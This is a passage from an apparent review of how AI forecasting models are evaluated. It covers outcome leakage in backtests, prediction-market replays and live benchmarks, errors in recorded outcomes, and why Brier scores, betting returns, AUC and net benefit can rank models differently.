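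This is probably because a model knows most about the world just before its cutoff, and this knowledge gradually goes out of date. A falling score can therefore reflect outdated knowledge, memorised answers to earlier questions, or both. Zhang and Stadie prove that more questions of the same kind cannot separate the two effects, so a correction needs outside information.

One way to estimate leakage is to compare the model with a second model that cannot know the outcomes. Suppose the first model beats the human forecasts by 0.05 on questions from before its cutoff and by 0.01 on later ones, a fall of 0.04. If the second model's advantage falls by 0.03 over the same questions, the remaining 0.01 is the estimated effect of leakage, and the first model's adjusted advantage on the earlier questions is 0.04. This works only if background knowledge fades at the same rate in both models. Another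 way is to look for a sudden drop at the cutoff, because memorised answers stop abruptly there, while background knowledge should fade gradually.

To test these methods, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a Qwen model on the same news-style documents, but removed the outcomes from one copy's documents. The methods detected the leak planted in the other copy, whose Brier score improved by about 0.01 with one document stating the answer and by 0.063 with 64.

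Even a partial memory of the outcome can improve a forecast's score a lot. If a forecast made without memory of the outcome has an error of e, and memory moves it a fraction w of the way to the true outcome, the remaining error is (1 − w)e and the Brier score is (1 − w)²e². Moving halfway cuts the score by 75%. In the drought year, a faint memory that raised adviser A's forecast from 0.2 to 0.6 would improve the score from 0.64 to 0.16.

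Zhang and Stadie found one clear sign of leakage among the current models they tested. GPT-5.5's advantage over forecasts that other GPT-5 models had made before the outcomes existed dropped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff. That estimate uses only 60 questions from before the cutoff. A comparison with models from other companies gave a smaller drop of 0.034, which could be chance.

The other models may still have leaks even though their scores did not drop, because the test could reliably detect only effects of about 0.05 to 0.11, depending on the model. Those effects are several times larger than the 0.015 gap between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5. The size of a drop is also hard to interpret. In the planted test, the drop was 0.052 but the true average effect was 0.024, partly because the added documents had also made the model worse on later questions.

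*Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) measured memory more directly by giving models only a date and asking whether US economic growth in that quarter had been above 2%. A model trained only on text up to 2011 had a discrimination of 0.64 overall and about 0.60 on later quarters, where it could not have known the answer and might be expected to score 0.5. Its habitual answers may have happened to fit periods of strong or weak growth.

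Seven ordinary open models scored between 0.66 and 0.83. A series of models that each answered only about years after their training ended scored 0.48, and six of the seven ordinary models did significantly better than that. This is good evidence that the ordinary models remembered what happened, although most of them were also larger.

The researchers then checked whether memory improved forecasts. Each model read statements and minutes from the US Federal Reserve, and a statistical program used its readings to estimate economic growth in the current quarter. The typical error of models that could remember the outcome ranged from 3.4% lower to 0.9% higher than that of models that could not. But with only 50 quarters of data, the test could not reliably detect reductions smaller than about 9% to 13%. Leaving out 2021 also turned every reduction in error into an increase. It is therefore unclear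 whether memory helped, and someone who looked only for suspiciously accurate forecasts would not have noticed that some models could remember the outcome.

### Replaying prediction markets

On a prediction market such as Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay a fixed amount if an event happens, so the price is a rough estimate of the event's probability. *HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) replays past Polymarket questions using a frozen archive of 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments. A database rule blocks anything written after the date set for each question, which prevents the misdating and later edits that affect web searches.

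Nine open models forecast the answers to 216 questions with and without access to the archive. Access improved the Brier scores of eight models. Qwen3-32B had the largest relative improvement, from 0.234 to 0.179. Access improved forecasts about sports and awards but worsened those about entertainment, where many questions asked whether a song would reach number one. Most songs don't, but the models treated fans' excitement as evidence that one would.

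The selection of questions probably exaggerates the benefit. A language model that was told the real outcome of each market searched the archive for posts supporting it, and Ye and colleagues kept only the markets for which the model rated the evidence as strong. This tends to remove cases where well-informed people expected the wrong result. In the simulated farm, following a seasonal forecast that is right 90% of the time averages 86.2. If the designer kept only the seasons when the forecast was right, following it would average 90, the same as if the farmer knew the weather in advance.

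The cutoff could also be too late for some questions. Ye and colleagues set the cutoff one day before a market closed, or at the archive's final day, 31 January 2026, if that came first. But a market can close well after the event that decides it. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) therefore dates Polymarket events by the first web report that satisfies the market's rules. Ye and colleagues write that on topics such as sports, a model that finds the right thread "can read the answer back". For most questions, the cutoff was the archive's final day, typically a few weeks before the market closed, so the problem may affect only a minority.

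Hindcast controls which text a model can read during the test, but the model may have already learned the outcome in training. Ye and colleagues addressed this by choosing models older than the questions. Testing newer models would require newer markets and an archive that extends beyond January 2026.

### Waiting for the answer

Asking about events that have not happened yet avoids all of these leaks, and Xu and colleagues call for more live testing of this kind. Live benchmarks such as ForecastBench and FutureX already do it. (Prophet Arena, another live benchmark, also measures betting returns.)

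The main drawback of a live test is delay. Bosse and colleagues generated 1,499 questions around the start of October 2025, collected evidence later that month and settled the answers in mid-January 2026. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in the meantime. The researchers could include it only because they had saved the evidence GPT-5 gathered in October, which they gave to Gemini along with the October date. For a model released after the test begins, a live test becomes a backtest, and the model's training data become a concern.

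The results of many decisions also take longer than three months to appear. A farmer learns the next year whether maize was the better crop, and a cancer trial may take five years to produce survival results. By then, the developer will probably have withdrawn the model that gave the advice.

Live tests also need many questions. If two models' Brier scores differ by 0.015 on average, and the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.15, it takes about 784 independent questions to tell the models apart. Forecasting sites have thousands of questions, but many are unsuitable. One question on Manifold is "Will I lift weights today?", and in late 2024 more than half of the site's questions each month had fewer than 12 forecasters. Questions that depend on the same event also provide less information than the same number of independent questions.

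Researchers can compromise by testing a model only on events between its training cutoff and today. Paleka and colleagues show that this period is shrinking, because developers release models sooner after the cutoff and replace them faster. The remaining questions cover only short periods, and skill at forecasting the next month may not carry over to the next five years.

### When the recorded outcome is wrong

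Both live tests and backtests need someone to record what happened. On Polymarket, a participant puts down a deposit and proposes an outcome, which becomes final unless someone challenges it. Holders of a digital token called UMA vote on disputed cases. Nechepurenko (2026) counted 1,604 disputes among 159,447 proposals, or about 1%, in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports a rate of about 1.5%.

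The dispute rate doesn't measure how often proposals are wrong. In *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), more than half of the challenges examined concerned proposals submitted too early. Some wrong proposals may also go unchallenged, and a vote can produce the wrong answer. In March 2025, a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the US before April, with about $7 million in trades, settled as yes although no qualifying agreement existed.

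Sometimes the question is unclear. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) describes a dispute over whether an interim agreement met a market's requirement for a "permanent" peace. Market creators can clarify their rules after trading starts, and Nechepurenko counted 1,549 such clarifications. A backtest that uses the original wording may score a model on a slightly different question from the one it answered, but using the later wording may reveal something about what happened.

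Many researchers now have language models look up the answers. Paleka and co-authors had earlier reported that 1% to 5% of these answers were wrong. Bosse and colleagues had an expert check 100 of their program's answers, spending an average of 13 minutes on each, and the expert found four errors. In two cases, the program had answered yes instead of no, or the reverse. The other two questions should have been cancelled because the required data did not exist.

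Even a few errors in the recorded outcomes can give overly cautious forecasters better scores. Under the logarithmic score, also used in the coin-flip example, a confident forecast can lose a great deal when a single outcome is recorded wrongly. For example, if none of many events happens but 5% are recorded as having happened, a forecaster who gives each event almost no chance can score worse than one who gives each a 5% chance.

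| Forecast | Logarithmic score, correct records | Logarithmic score, 5% wrong | Brier score, 5% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −0.001 | −0.346 | 0.0499 |
| 5% | −0.051 | −0.199 | 0.0475 |

The forecaster who says 0.1% has the better logarithmic score (closer to zero) when the records are correct, but the forecaster who says 5% scores much better when the records contain the errors. With the errors, the 5% forecaster also has the better Brier score, but only slightly, because the Brier penalty for a single forecast is at most 1.

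In general, if an event has probability p and a proportion η of all records are wrong, the records will say yes with probability η + (1 − 2η)p. This is closer to one half than p is. Paleka and colleagues consider a forecaster who knows every true probability, on questions whose probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. They prove that this forecaster can improve the expected logarithmic score by never going below

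t = 2η / (1 + 2η)

or above 1 − t. With 5% of records wrong, the best limits are about 9% and 91%. The average improvement is small, from −0.550 to −0.545, but it would be larger on a test with many near-certain events.

Those limits would make the forecasts worse for decisions about rare disasters. Someone who can insure a $100,000 building for $2,000 a year and cares only about average cost should buy the insurance only if the yearly chance of losing the building is above 2%. If the true chance is 0.1%, a forecaster who never gives a probability below 9% will lead them to pay $2,000 to avoid an expected loss of $100.

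## Why better forecasts need not give better decisions

Many decisions depend only on whether a probability is above or below a threshold, such as the 2% at which insuring the $100,000 building becomes worthwhile. On a prediction market, the threshold is the price. A contract that costs 50 cents and pays $1 if an event happens is worth buying when the event's probability is above 50%. When the probability is lower, it is better to buy the opposite contract, which pays $1 if the event doesn't happen.

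*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the better of two forecasts leads to the worse bet. The event has a true probability of 60%, and the price is 50 cents.

| Forecast | Expected Brier score | Bet | Expected profit per contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.2625 | No | −$0.10 |
| 90% | 0.33 | Yes | +$0.10 |

The 45% forecast is closer to the truth and has the better Brier score, but it is on the wrong side of the price.

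If the true probability is 60%, a 45% forecast leads to the wrong bet at any price between 45 and 60 cents, and a 90% forecast does so at any price between 60 and 90 cents. The Brier score in effect averages over all possible prices. Suppose a bettor has to buy one contract, yes or no, at a price drawn uniformly at random between 0 and $1. If the true probability is p*, a bettor who follows a forecast p earns (p − p*)² less on average than one who knows p*. The forecast's expected Brier score exceeds the lowest possible score by the same amount. This is 0.0225 for the 45% forecast and 0.09 for the 90% forecast, so the 45% forecast is the better guide for someone who doesn't know what the price will be. Someone who can trade only at 50 cents should still prefer the 90% forecast, because it leads to the right bet at that price.

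Both forecasts are worse than the price, which has an expected Brier score of 0.25. If a forecast for a single yes-or-no event is closer to the truth than the price is, it must be on the same side of the price as the truth. This may not hold when a forecaster beats the market only on average over many events, or when an event has more than two possible outcomes.

### What each score measures

Accuracy is how often the answer a forecaster considers more likely turns out to be right. If an event has a 60% chance, a forecaster who says 60% and one who says 100% both predict yes, and both are right 60% of the time. But someone deciding whether to pay 80 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the event happens needs to know which forecast to believe, because the contract is worth 60 cents under the first and $1 under the second.

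The Brier score separates these two forecasters, who average 0.24 and 0.40, but it depends heavily on the mix of questions. A forecaster who always predicts the base rate b for a type of event has an expected score of b(1 − b), which is 0.25 for events that happen half the time and 0.0475 for events that happen 5% of the time. Paleka and colleagues describe a test with 50 questions of each kind. A forecaster who answers every rare-event question perfectly but predicts the base rate on the others scores 0.125. One who predicts the base rate for rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the others scores about 0.1, and ranks higher.

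The stakes determine which forecaster is more useful. Suppose the rare events are floods, each costing an unprepared town $1 million, and preparing costs $60,000. Towns that knew only the 5% average rate would not prepare, and 50 of them would together lose $2.5 million on average. With perfect forecasts, only the towns that were going to flood would prepare, and the average total would fall to $150,000. If each of the other 50 questions involves a possible loss of $10,000, perfect answers to all of them could not be worth more than $500,000.

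A raw Brier score means little without a baseline. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six older models on 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions without giving them any news or prices. On questions settled from the end of June 2025 onwards, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192. A forecaster who never read the questions and always gave the overall share of yes answers would have scored about 0.216, so the Claude models were only slightly better. A small Qwen model scored 0.234, which is worse than that baseline. Scores also varied more by topic than by model version. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 on geopolitics (only 34 questions) and 0.205 on sports, while the largest difference between an older and a newer Claude model was 0.009.

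A better-informed forecaster can look worse calibrated. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals choosing one of their number as pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated, because exactly one in 100 is elected. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and about 0.5% to each of the other 95. One of the five front-runners wins, which is 20% of them rather than the forecast 10%, so the second forecaster looks worse calibrated despite knowing much more. The second forecaster does have the better Brier score, 0.0085 against 0.0099, where lower is better.

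Part of the trouble is that all 100 questions depend on the same event. If one of the five front-runners won about half of all conclaves, the second forecaster would look well calibrated over many of them.

Calibration still matters because people use probabilities to decide how much to risk. Yang and colleagues describe a forecaster who always says 0% or 100% and is nearly always right. If that forecaster is right 99% of the time, the Brier score is an excellent 0.01. But someone who trusts the forecasts completely and stakes everything on each one has only a 37% chance of avoiding ruin over 100 independent bets.

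Market return measures a forecast against the market price, so a forecaster who agrees with every price has nothing to gain from betting, however accurate those prices are.

### Prophet Arena

Yang and colleagues built the live benchmark Prophet Arena to compare these measures on real events. It takes open questions from Kalshi, a US prediction market, and gives every model the same news articles and current prices. The October 2025 results cover 1,367 events, 76% of them in sports. Many events include several contracts, such as one for each team that might win a league. To measure returns, the researchers simulated betting $1 on whichever side of each contract the model's forecast favoured.

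The table shows the market price and some of the 23 models, all of which are now old. The ranks are out of 24 because they include the market.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Rank | Calibration error | Return per $1 (95% interval) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 0.184 | 1 | 0.042 | 0.943 (0.901 to 0.985) | 6 |
| Market price | 0.187 | 3 | 0.069 | 0.899 (0.856 to 0.942) | 10 |
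| o3 | 0.188 | 5 | 0.030 | 0.959 (0.850 to 1.068) | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | 6 | 0.043 | 0.864 (0.812 to 0.916) | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.193 | 10 | 0.054 | 0.982 (0.889 to 1.075) | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 0.198 | 16 | 0.058 | 0.970 (0.866 to 1.074) | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.303 | 24 | 0.165 | 0.884 (0.826 to 0.942) | 14 |

GPT-5 had the best Brier score, slightly ahead of the market, but lost 5.7 cents per dollar. Every other model also lost money on average. GPT-4o ranked 16th on Brier score and second on return, while Grok 4 ranked sixth on Brier score and 21st on return. Luck could explain much of the difference between the two rankings, since the intervals for most returns overlap. GPT-5's lead over the market in Brier score is also small compared with the uncertainty in each score, which is about 0.006.

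The market's own return of 0.899 depends on how the program breaks ties, because a forecast equal to the price gives no reason to bet on either side.

One reason a good Brier score didn't lead to profit is that a dollar buys many more cheap contracts than expensive ones. Suppose a contract costs 5 cents, the model's forecast is 6%, and the true probability is 3%. The model's expected Brier score is only 0.0005 worse than the market's. But $1 buys 20 contracts worth 3 cents each, so the bet loses 40 cents on average. A few small errors about unlikely events can cancel the profit from much better forecasts elsewhere.

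Ranking the models by Sharpe ratio instead moved Claude Opus 4.1 from first place to 14th. But all the ratios were negative. Dividing a loss by a larger standard deviation brings the ratio closer to zero, so of two losing models, the one with more volatile returns can rank higher.

The mix of questions also affected the scores here. On a subset of 152 events split equally among sports, entertainment, politics and everything else, GPT-5 scored 0.128 and the market 0.149. Claude Opus 4.1's score of 0.183 on Li and colleagues' questions, without news or prices, can't be compared with GPT-5's 0.184 in Prophet Arena because the two tests used different questions.

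### When a forecast makes money

Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, worked out how to bet so that a better forecast does lead to profit. Three of the five researchers had also worked on Prophet Arena. For a yes-or-no event, their rule based on the Brier score is to buy 2(p − q) contracts, where p is the forecast and q is the price. A negative number means betting on no. The expected profit is then

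profit = score gap + divergence − liquidity loss

The *score gap* is the market's expected Brier score minus the forecaster's, so it is positive when the forecaster is better. The *divergence* is (p − q)², the squared difference between the forecast and the price. The *liquidity loss* is the extra cost of a large order. If a bettor wants 80 contracts but only 40 are on offer at 50 cents and the other 40 cost 55 cents, the liquidity loss is $2.

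Here is the formula applied to the earlier example, with a price of 50 cents and a true probability of 60%:

| Forecast | Bet | Score gap | Divergence | Profit before liquidity loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.1 no contracts | −0.0125 | 0.0025 | −$0.01 |
| 60% | 0.2 yes contracts | 0.01 | 0.01 | $0.02 |
| 90% | 0.8 yes contracts | −0.08 | 0.16 | $0.08 |

Divergence is never negative, so a forecaster who is less accurate than the market can still make a profit. The 60% and 90% forecasts both earn 20 cents per dollar staked. The 90% forecast earns the most in total only because it leads to the largest bet.

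Scores and profit used to be more closely linked. In some older prediction markets, a program sold all the contracts and raised the price with every purchase. If the program sets prices using the Brier score, the 90% forecaster would move the price from 50 to 90 cents, paying an average of 70 cents for contracts worth 60. The forecaster would lose $0.08, exactly the score gap, because divergence and liquidity loss cancel out. They need not cancel out on Kalshi and Polymarket, where traders buy from and sell to one another.

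The size of each bet matters because a forecaster can be more accurate than the market on average and still be on the wrong side of most prices. Suppose six contracts cost 50 cents each. For one, the forecast and the true probability are both 70%. For the other five, the forecast is 49% and the true probability is 55%. The forecasts have a better average Brier score than the prices. But buying one contract on the side each forecast favors gains an average of 20 cents on the first event and loses 5 cents on each of the others, for a total loss of 5 cents. Under Gu and colleagues' rule, the first bet is 20 times as large as each of the others, and the total is a profit of 7.5 cents.

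The *Kelly criterion* is a betting rule that maximises the long-run growth of a bettor's money if the forecast is correct, but it can fail when there are three or more outcomes. In an example by Gu and colleagues, a bettor following the rule divides $1 among three outcomes in proportion to their forecast probabilities.

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probability | 10% | 10% | 80% |
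| Price | $0.80 | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Forecast, and share of the $1 | 64% | 32% | 4% |
| Contracts bought | 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Expected payout | $0.08 | $0.32 | $0.32 |

The bettor spends $1 and gets back 72 cents on average, even though the forecasts are closer to the truth than the prices (a total squared error of 0.918 compared with 0.980). The example is extreme, since both the forecaster and the market give the most likely outcome a very low probability. Under Gu and colleagues' rule, the bettor bets on outcome 2 and against the other two, with an expected profit of 14 cents. They prove that, apart from trivial changes such as doubling every bet, no other rule always makes an expected profit when the forecaster has a better expected score than the market.

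### Simulated returns on 94,453 forecasts

Gu and colleagues tested their rule on 94,453 forecasts of resolved events on Kalshi and Polymarket. The forecasts came from 18 models, counting different prompts for the same model separately. The table shows results for six of the 18, as percentages of the money staked.

| Model | Score gap | Divergence | Return | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (B) | +11.7 | +27.2 | +38.9% | 27.4 to 50.9 |
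| Claude Fable 5 | +12.3 | +16.7 | +29.0% | 16.7 to 42.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +10.9 | +15.9 | +26.7% | 14.4 to 41.4 |
| GPT-5.5 (B) | −15.4 | +32.2 | +16.8% | 2.3 to 33.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | −65.0 | +64.8 | −0.2% | −7.8 to 7.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −52.4 | +45.6 | −6.8% | −13.2 to −0.1 |

GPT-5.5 (B) scored below the market but made money because its forecasts were often far from the price. Of the 13 models that did not beat the market's score, it was the only one to make a clear profit, and with that many models, one such result could be luck. All five models that beat the market's score made a clear profit, so in these data, beating the market's score was a fairly good guide to whether a model would make money.

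These returns are simulated, and the simulation assumes that buying contracts never moves the price. That is generous for thinly traded markets, where an order could quickly use up the contracts on offer. The models also forecast different sets of events, so small differences between models mean little.

The researchers also tried other ways of turning the same forecasts into bets. These are the returns implied by their comparisons for Claude Fable 5:

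| Betting rule | Return |
|---|---|
| Stake proportional to the gap between forecast and price | +29.0% |
| A fixed total budget, divided using a Kelly-style ratio | +12.2% |
| Equal stakes on every contract | +2.2% |
| Larger stakes where the gap is smaller | −4.6% |
| One equal stake per event, on the contract with the largest gap | −19.3% |
| Kelly criterion, reinvesting the winnings | −100.0% |

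The forecasts were identical in every row, so all the differences come from how the forecasts were turned into bets. A benchmark that reports results for only one betting rule is therefore partly testing that rule.

The Kelly result may not be a fair test. For a yes-or-no event with forecast probability p and market price q, the Kelly criterion stakes a fraction (p − q)/(1 − q) of the bettor's money on yes, or (q − p)/q on no. Gu and colleagues print a formula that divides by 1 − q in both cases. If a yes contract costs 95 cents and the forecast is 85%, the correct stake on no is about 11% of the bettor's money, but the printed formula gives 200%, which requires borrowing. If the simulation used that formula, it would often have bet far too much. Its results were erratic, since the same method produced a profit of more than 1,200% from GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts.

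Another test used four artificial forecasters with the same average Brier score but different forecasting patterns. When all four were worse than the market by the same amount, they lost between 30% and 77% of the money they staked. The one that lost most always stayed fairly close to the market price, so to score that badly it had to be on the wrong side of the price about 93% of the time. When all four were better than the market by the same amount, their profits ranged from 38% to 49%.

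### A month of trading with $200

Gu and colleagues also gave Gemini 3 Pro web search and $200 of real money to trade on Kalshi for 26 days in April and May 2026. It completed 236 orders in 129 markets, paid $26.31 in fees and finished with $360.67, a return of 80.33%. Without the three best and three worst trades, the return was 24.2%, so those six trades produced most of the profit. The trial was also too short to rule out luck.

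One of the agent's successful trades was in a market on whether the US president would sign any executive orders between 19 and 25 April. A "yes" contract cost 66 cents. According to Gemini's output, a widely reported order dated from 18 April, a day too early to count, and other traders had probably confused the dates. The agent bought "no" at 37 cents, and the president signed nothing that week. It made $19.23 on the trade, partly by selling some contracts early as the price moved in its favour.

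The agent reviewed its holdings every two hours and could sell early, so it could profit by predicting the next price even if it was wrong about the event itself. Its profit can therefore reflect a skill that is useful to a trader but not to someone affected by the event's outcome.

The researchers present the pilot as a test of whether their method can work with real fees and limited supply, not as proof of a lasting advantage. One of them, Nicole Kagan, works at Kalshi Research. Kalshi charges fees on trades, so it stands to gain if people believe good forecasts make money there. The small budget helped the pilot, because orders of a few dollars barely affect the price.

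### The market as a reference

Many forecasting benchmarks use the market price or a crowd's average forecast as the standard to beat. A model can match that standard by copying it. In Prophet Arena, models that saw the prices but no news did only slightly worse than models that saw both.

Hiding the price doesn't completely solve this problem. Paleka and colleagues mention a Manifold question about whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on it and explaining their reasoning since May 2023, so a model could have picked up their forecasts in training or from a web search. Some benchmarks score questions that have no answer yet against the crowd's current forecast, so a model that copies the crowd gets a perfect score. Paleka and colleagues suggest measuring how much a model improves on the crowd instead.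 Designers could then show every model the crowd's forecast, since copying it would earn no points.

Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, measured how much the market price helps a forecasting system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. In this system, several agents search the news separately, and a supervisor agent investigates the points on which they disagree. A final correction moves the forecast away from 50%, because language models tend to be too cautious. On 76 questions from prediction markets, they compared versions of the system with and without search, and with and without the market price.

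| | Brier score without the price | Brier score with the price |
|---|---|---|
| Model without search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Model with search | 0.085 | 0.075 |

The price alone scored 0.096, so a model that saw the price but couldn't search would have done better by repeating it. So would the leading system from an earlier study, which also had the price and scored 0.109 on these questions. Alur and colleagues reasonably warn that giving models the price can hide differences in skill that would matter where no market exists. These results support the warning only weakly, because search improved the score nearly as much with the price (0.028) as without it (0.031).

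On a harder set of 1,610 questions from busier markets, the full system scored 0.1258 and the market 0.1106. Yet a blend of the two beat the market alone. This can happen when the two make different mistakes. If a blend gives a weight of w to the system and 1 − w to the market, its Brier score is

(1 − w)M + wA − w(1 − w)D

where M is the market's score, A is the system's score and D is the average squared difference between their forecasts. A small weight on the system improves on the market whenever D is greater than A − M, which is 0.0152 here. Forecasts that typically differ from the price by more than about 12 percentage points would be enough.

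This is also the condition for profit before liquidity loss under Gu and colleagues' rule, since A − M is the score gap with its sign reversed. Someone who already knows the price can therefore still benefit from a forecaster who is worse than the market, but gains nothing from one who copies it perfectly.

Market prices can also be badly wrong. In late January 2026, a contract on whether Dallas would get more than two inches of rain that month cost 98 cents. The US National Weather Service had recorded only 0.48 inches by 23 January, and a coming storm was likely to add less than an inch. The market also put a higher probability on more than three inches than on more than two, which is impossible because any total above three inches is also above two. Gu and colleagues suggest that few people were trading or that some prices were out of date. Gemini 3 gave a 22% probability of more than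 two inches, and the total stayed below two. A benchmark that used the price as its label would have marked this forecast as a large error.

How a model's forecast compares with the market price also depends on when the model makes it. In Prophet Arena, several leading models beat the market when an event was still far off, but the market was more accurate in the last few hours because traders reacted faster to news. Yang and colleagues therefore left out forecasts made within three hours of an event's resolution.

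### What profit leaves out

A forecast can help a decision maker without making money on a market. Suppose a market correctly puts the chance of drought at 20%, and a model gives the farmer the same figure. Nobody can profit by betting on this forecast, but the farmer can use it to choose maize, which is worth $26,000 more on average than sorghum. Now suppose the true chance is 25% and the model forecasts 25%, while the price stays at 20 cents. A bettor earns 5 cents per contract on average, but the farmer gains nothing from the extra accuracy, because maize is the better crop at any probability below 57%.

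Profit also depends on other people's mistakes. If many traders start using the same model, prices will move towards its forecasts until there is little profit left, even though its advice to the farmer will be as good as before.

Many decisions depend on events that have no market price, such as whether a particular patient will survive an operation. A doctor needs to know whether acting on a forecast does more good than harm at the threshold that suits the patient. Measures such as net benefit are meant to capture this.

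Average profit per dollar also ignores risk. In the example with a price of 50 cents and a true probability of 60%, forecasts of 60% and 90% have the same expected return per dollar staked. But people who trust a forecast use it to decide how much to stake. Someone following the Kelly criterion would stake 20% of their money on each bet with the 60% forecast and 80% with the 90% forecast. If they started with $1,000 and won six of ten bets, which is the typical result, they would end up with $1,223 using the first forecast and $54 using the second.

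## What ranking metrics hide about decisions

A doctor who treats everyone above a certain risk needs a model whose probabilities fall on the correct side of that level. Many popular measures score a model only on whether it puts cases or options in the right order, which isn't enough to decide when to act.

### Three ways to score an order

The best known of these measures is the *AUC*, the usual name for what earlier sections called discrimination: the chance that a random positive case, such as an ill patient, scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting as half. A perfect order gives 1. (AUC stands for "area under the curve", because the same number is the area under a graph of correct detections against false alarms at every possible cut-off.)

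*Precision among the top K* is the share of the K highest-scoring cases that are positive. If 30 of the 50 highest-scoring patients are ill, precision among the top 50 is 60%.

*NDCG*, or normalised discounted cumulative gain, scores a ranked list of options. Each option has a gain g, such as 1 if it is useful and 0 if it isn't, and the gain counts for less further down the list:

DCG = Σ gᵢ / log₂(i + 1)

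Here i is the position in the list. NDCG is this sum divided by the highest sum possible for any ordering of the list. NDCG at 10 counts only the first ten positions.

None of the three depends on the size of the differences between scores. A model that gives every ill patient 30.1% and every healthy patient 30.0% has the same AUC as one that gives them 90% and 10%. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave its AUC at 0.91, but doctors who followed it would then advise even women at extremely high risk against advanced surgery.

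### A perfect ranking that treats everyone

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, and doctors treat anyone whose probability of illness is at least 20%. That threshold implies that the benefit of treating an ill patient is four times the harm of treating a healthy one. Model X gives every ill patient a 60% probability of illness and every healthy patient 30%. Model Y gives 80 of the ill patients and 90 of the healthy ones 47%, and everyone else 2.4%.

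X has an AUC of 1. Y puts the ill patient first in 72% of pairs and ties in another 26%, so its AUC is 0.72 + 0.13 = 0.85.

*Net benefit* measures what happens when doctors act on the forecasts. With n patients and a threshold of t, it is

NB = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

where TP (true positives) is the number of ill patients treated and FP (false positives) is the number of healthy patients treated. At a threshold of 20%, each healthy patient treated cancels a quarter of the benefit of treating an ill one.

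| Policy | Ill patients treated | Healthy patients treated | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow model X | 100 | 900 | −0.125 |
| Follow model Y | 80 | 90 | 0.0575 |
| Treat everyone | 100 | 900 | −0.125 |
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treat only the ill | 100 | 0 | 0.1 |

All of X's forecasts are above 20%, so doctors who follow it treat everyone and do more harm than if they had treated nobody. Following Y is worth as much as treating 57.5 ill patients per 1,000 and no healthy ones.

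*Decision curve analysis* plots a model's net benefit over a range of thresholds, alongside the net benefit of treating everyone and of treating nobody. Hoessly (2026) explains in *Why Decision Curves Go Above or Below Treat-All and Treat-None* that a model beats treating nobody if the rate of illness among the patients it flags is above the threshold, and beats treating everyone if the rate among the other patients is below the threshold. X flags everyone, and only 10% of them are ill. Of the patients Y flags, 47% are ill, compared with 2.4% of the others, so Y passes both tests.

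A high AUC doesn't guarantee a large benefit, even when the forecasts are on a sensible scale. Van Calster and colleagues checked the ADNEX model on 894 women, 434 of whom had malignant tumours. At the commonly recommended threshold of 10%, the model flagged 414 of the malignant tumours and 164 of the benign ones, for a net benefit of 0.44. By the same formula, giving everyone advanced surgery would score 0.43. Following the model would spare 296 women with benign tumours from advanced surgery but miss 20 cancers. At this threshold, one missed cancer counts as much as nine unnecessary operations, so the net gain is equivalent to avoiding 116 unnecessary operations.

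### The case for ranking well

X is easy to repair. Comparing its forecasts with the outcomes shows that everyone with a forecast of 60% was ill and nobody with a forecast of 30% was. Changing these forecasts to 100% and 0% is called *recalibration*. Doctors would then treat exactly the 100 ill patients, and the net benefit would rise to 0.1, the highest possible. Recalibration can't repair Y in this way because Y gives 80 ill patients and 90 healthy ones the same score.

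Van Calster and colleagues reject the claim that AUC is misleading. AUC measures how well a model separates people with a condition from people without it, and recalibration can't improve that separation. They recommend reporting AUC with a calibration plot, a measure such as net benefit, and a plot of the forecasts for each group. But they also say that no AUC is high enough to show that a model is useful.

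Recalibration requires outcomes from patients similar to those the doctors will treat. In *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, Rothblum and Yona (2022) consider what to do when we lack those outcomes and know only a limit on how far the forecasts might be from the true rates. They choose the cut-off that minimises the largest possible regret compared with the best cut-off in hindsight. Suppose a missed case is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, so that doctors should treat patients whose true probability of illness is above 5%. It may then make sense to treat a patient with a forecast of 4%, in case the forecast is too low. Lowering the cut-off would not help with X, though, because its forecasts for healthy patients are too high.

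### Regret behind the familiar measures

*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) shows that several common measures are averages of the same kind of regret. It describes a treatment decision by one number, c, which is the cost of treatment divided by the loss from leaving an ill patient untreated. If that loss is 1, the regret from treating a healthy patient is c. The regret from not treating an ill patient is 1 − c, because not treating saves the cost of treatment. Treatment is worthwhile when the probability of illness is above c, so c is also the treatment threshold.

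Regret here is relative to the best action in hindsight, which is to treat everyone who is ill and nobody else. With FN for the number of ill patients left untreated (false negatives), the average regret per patient is

R(c) = c × FP/n + (1 − c) × FN/n

At c = 0.2, this is 0.18 for X and 0.034 for Y. If π is the proportion of patients who are ill, then

NB = π − R(c)/(1 − c)

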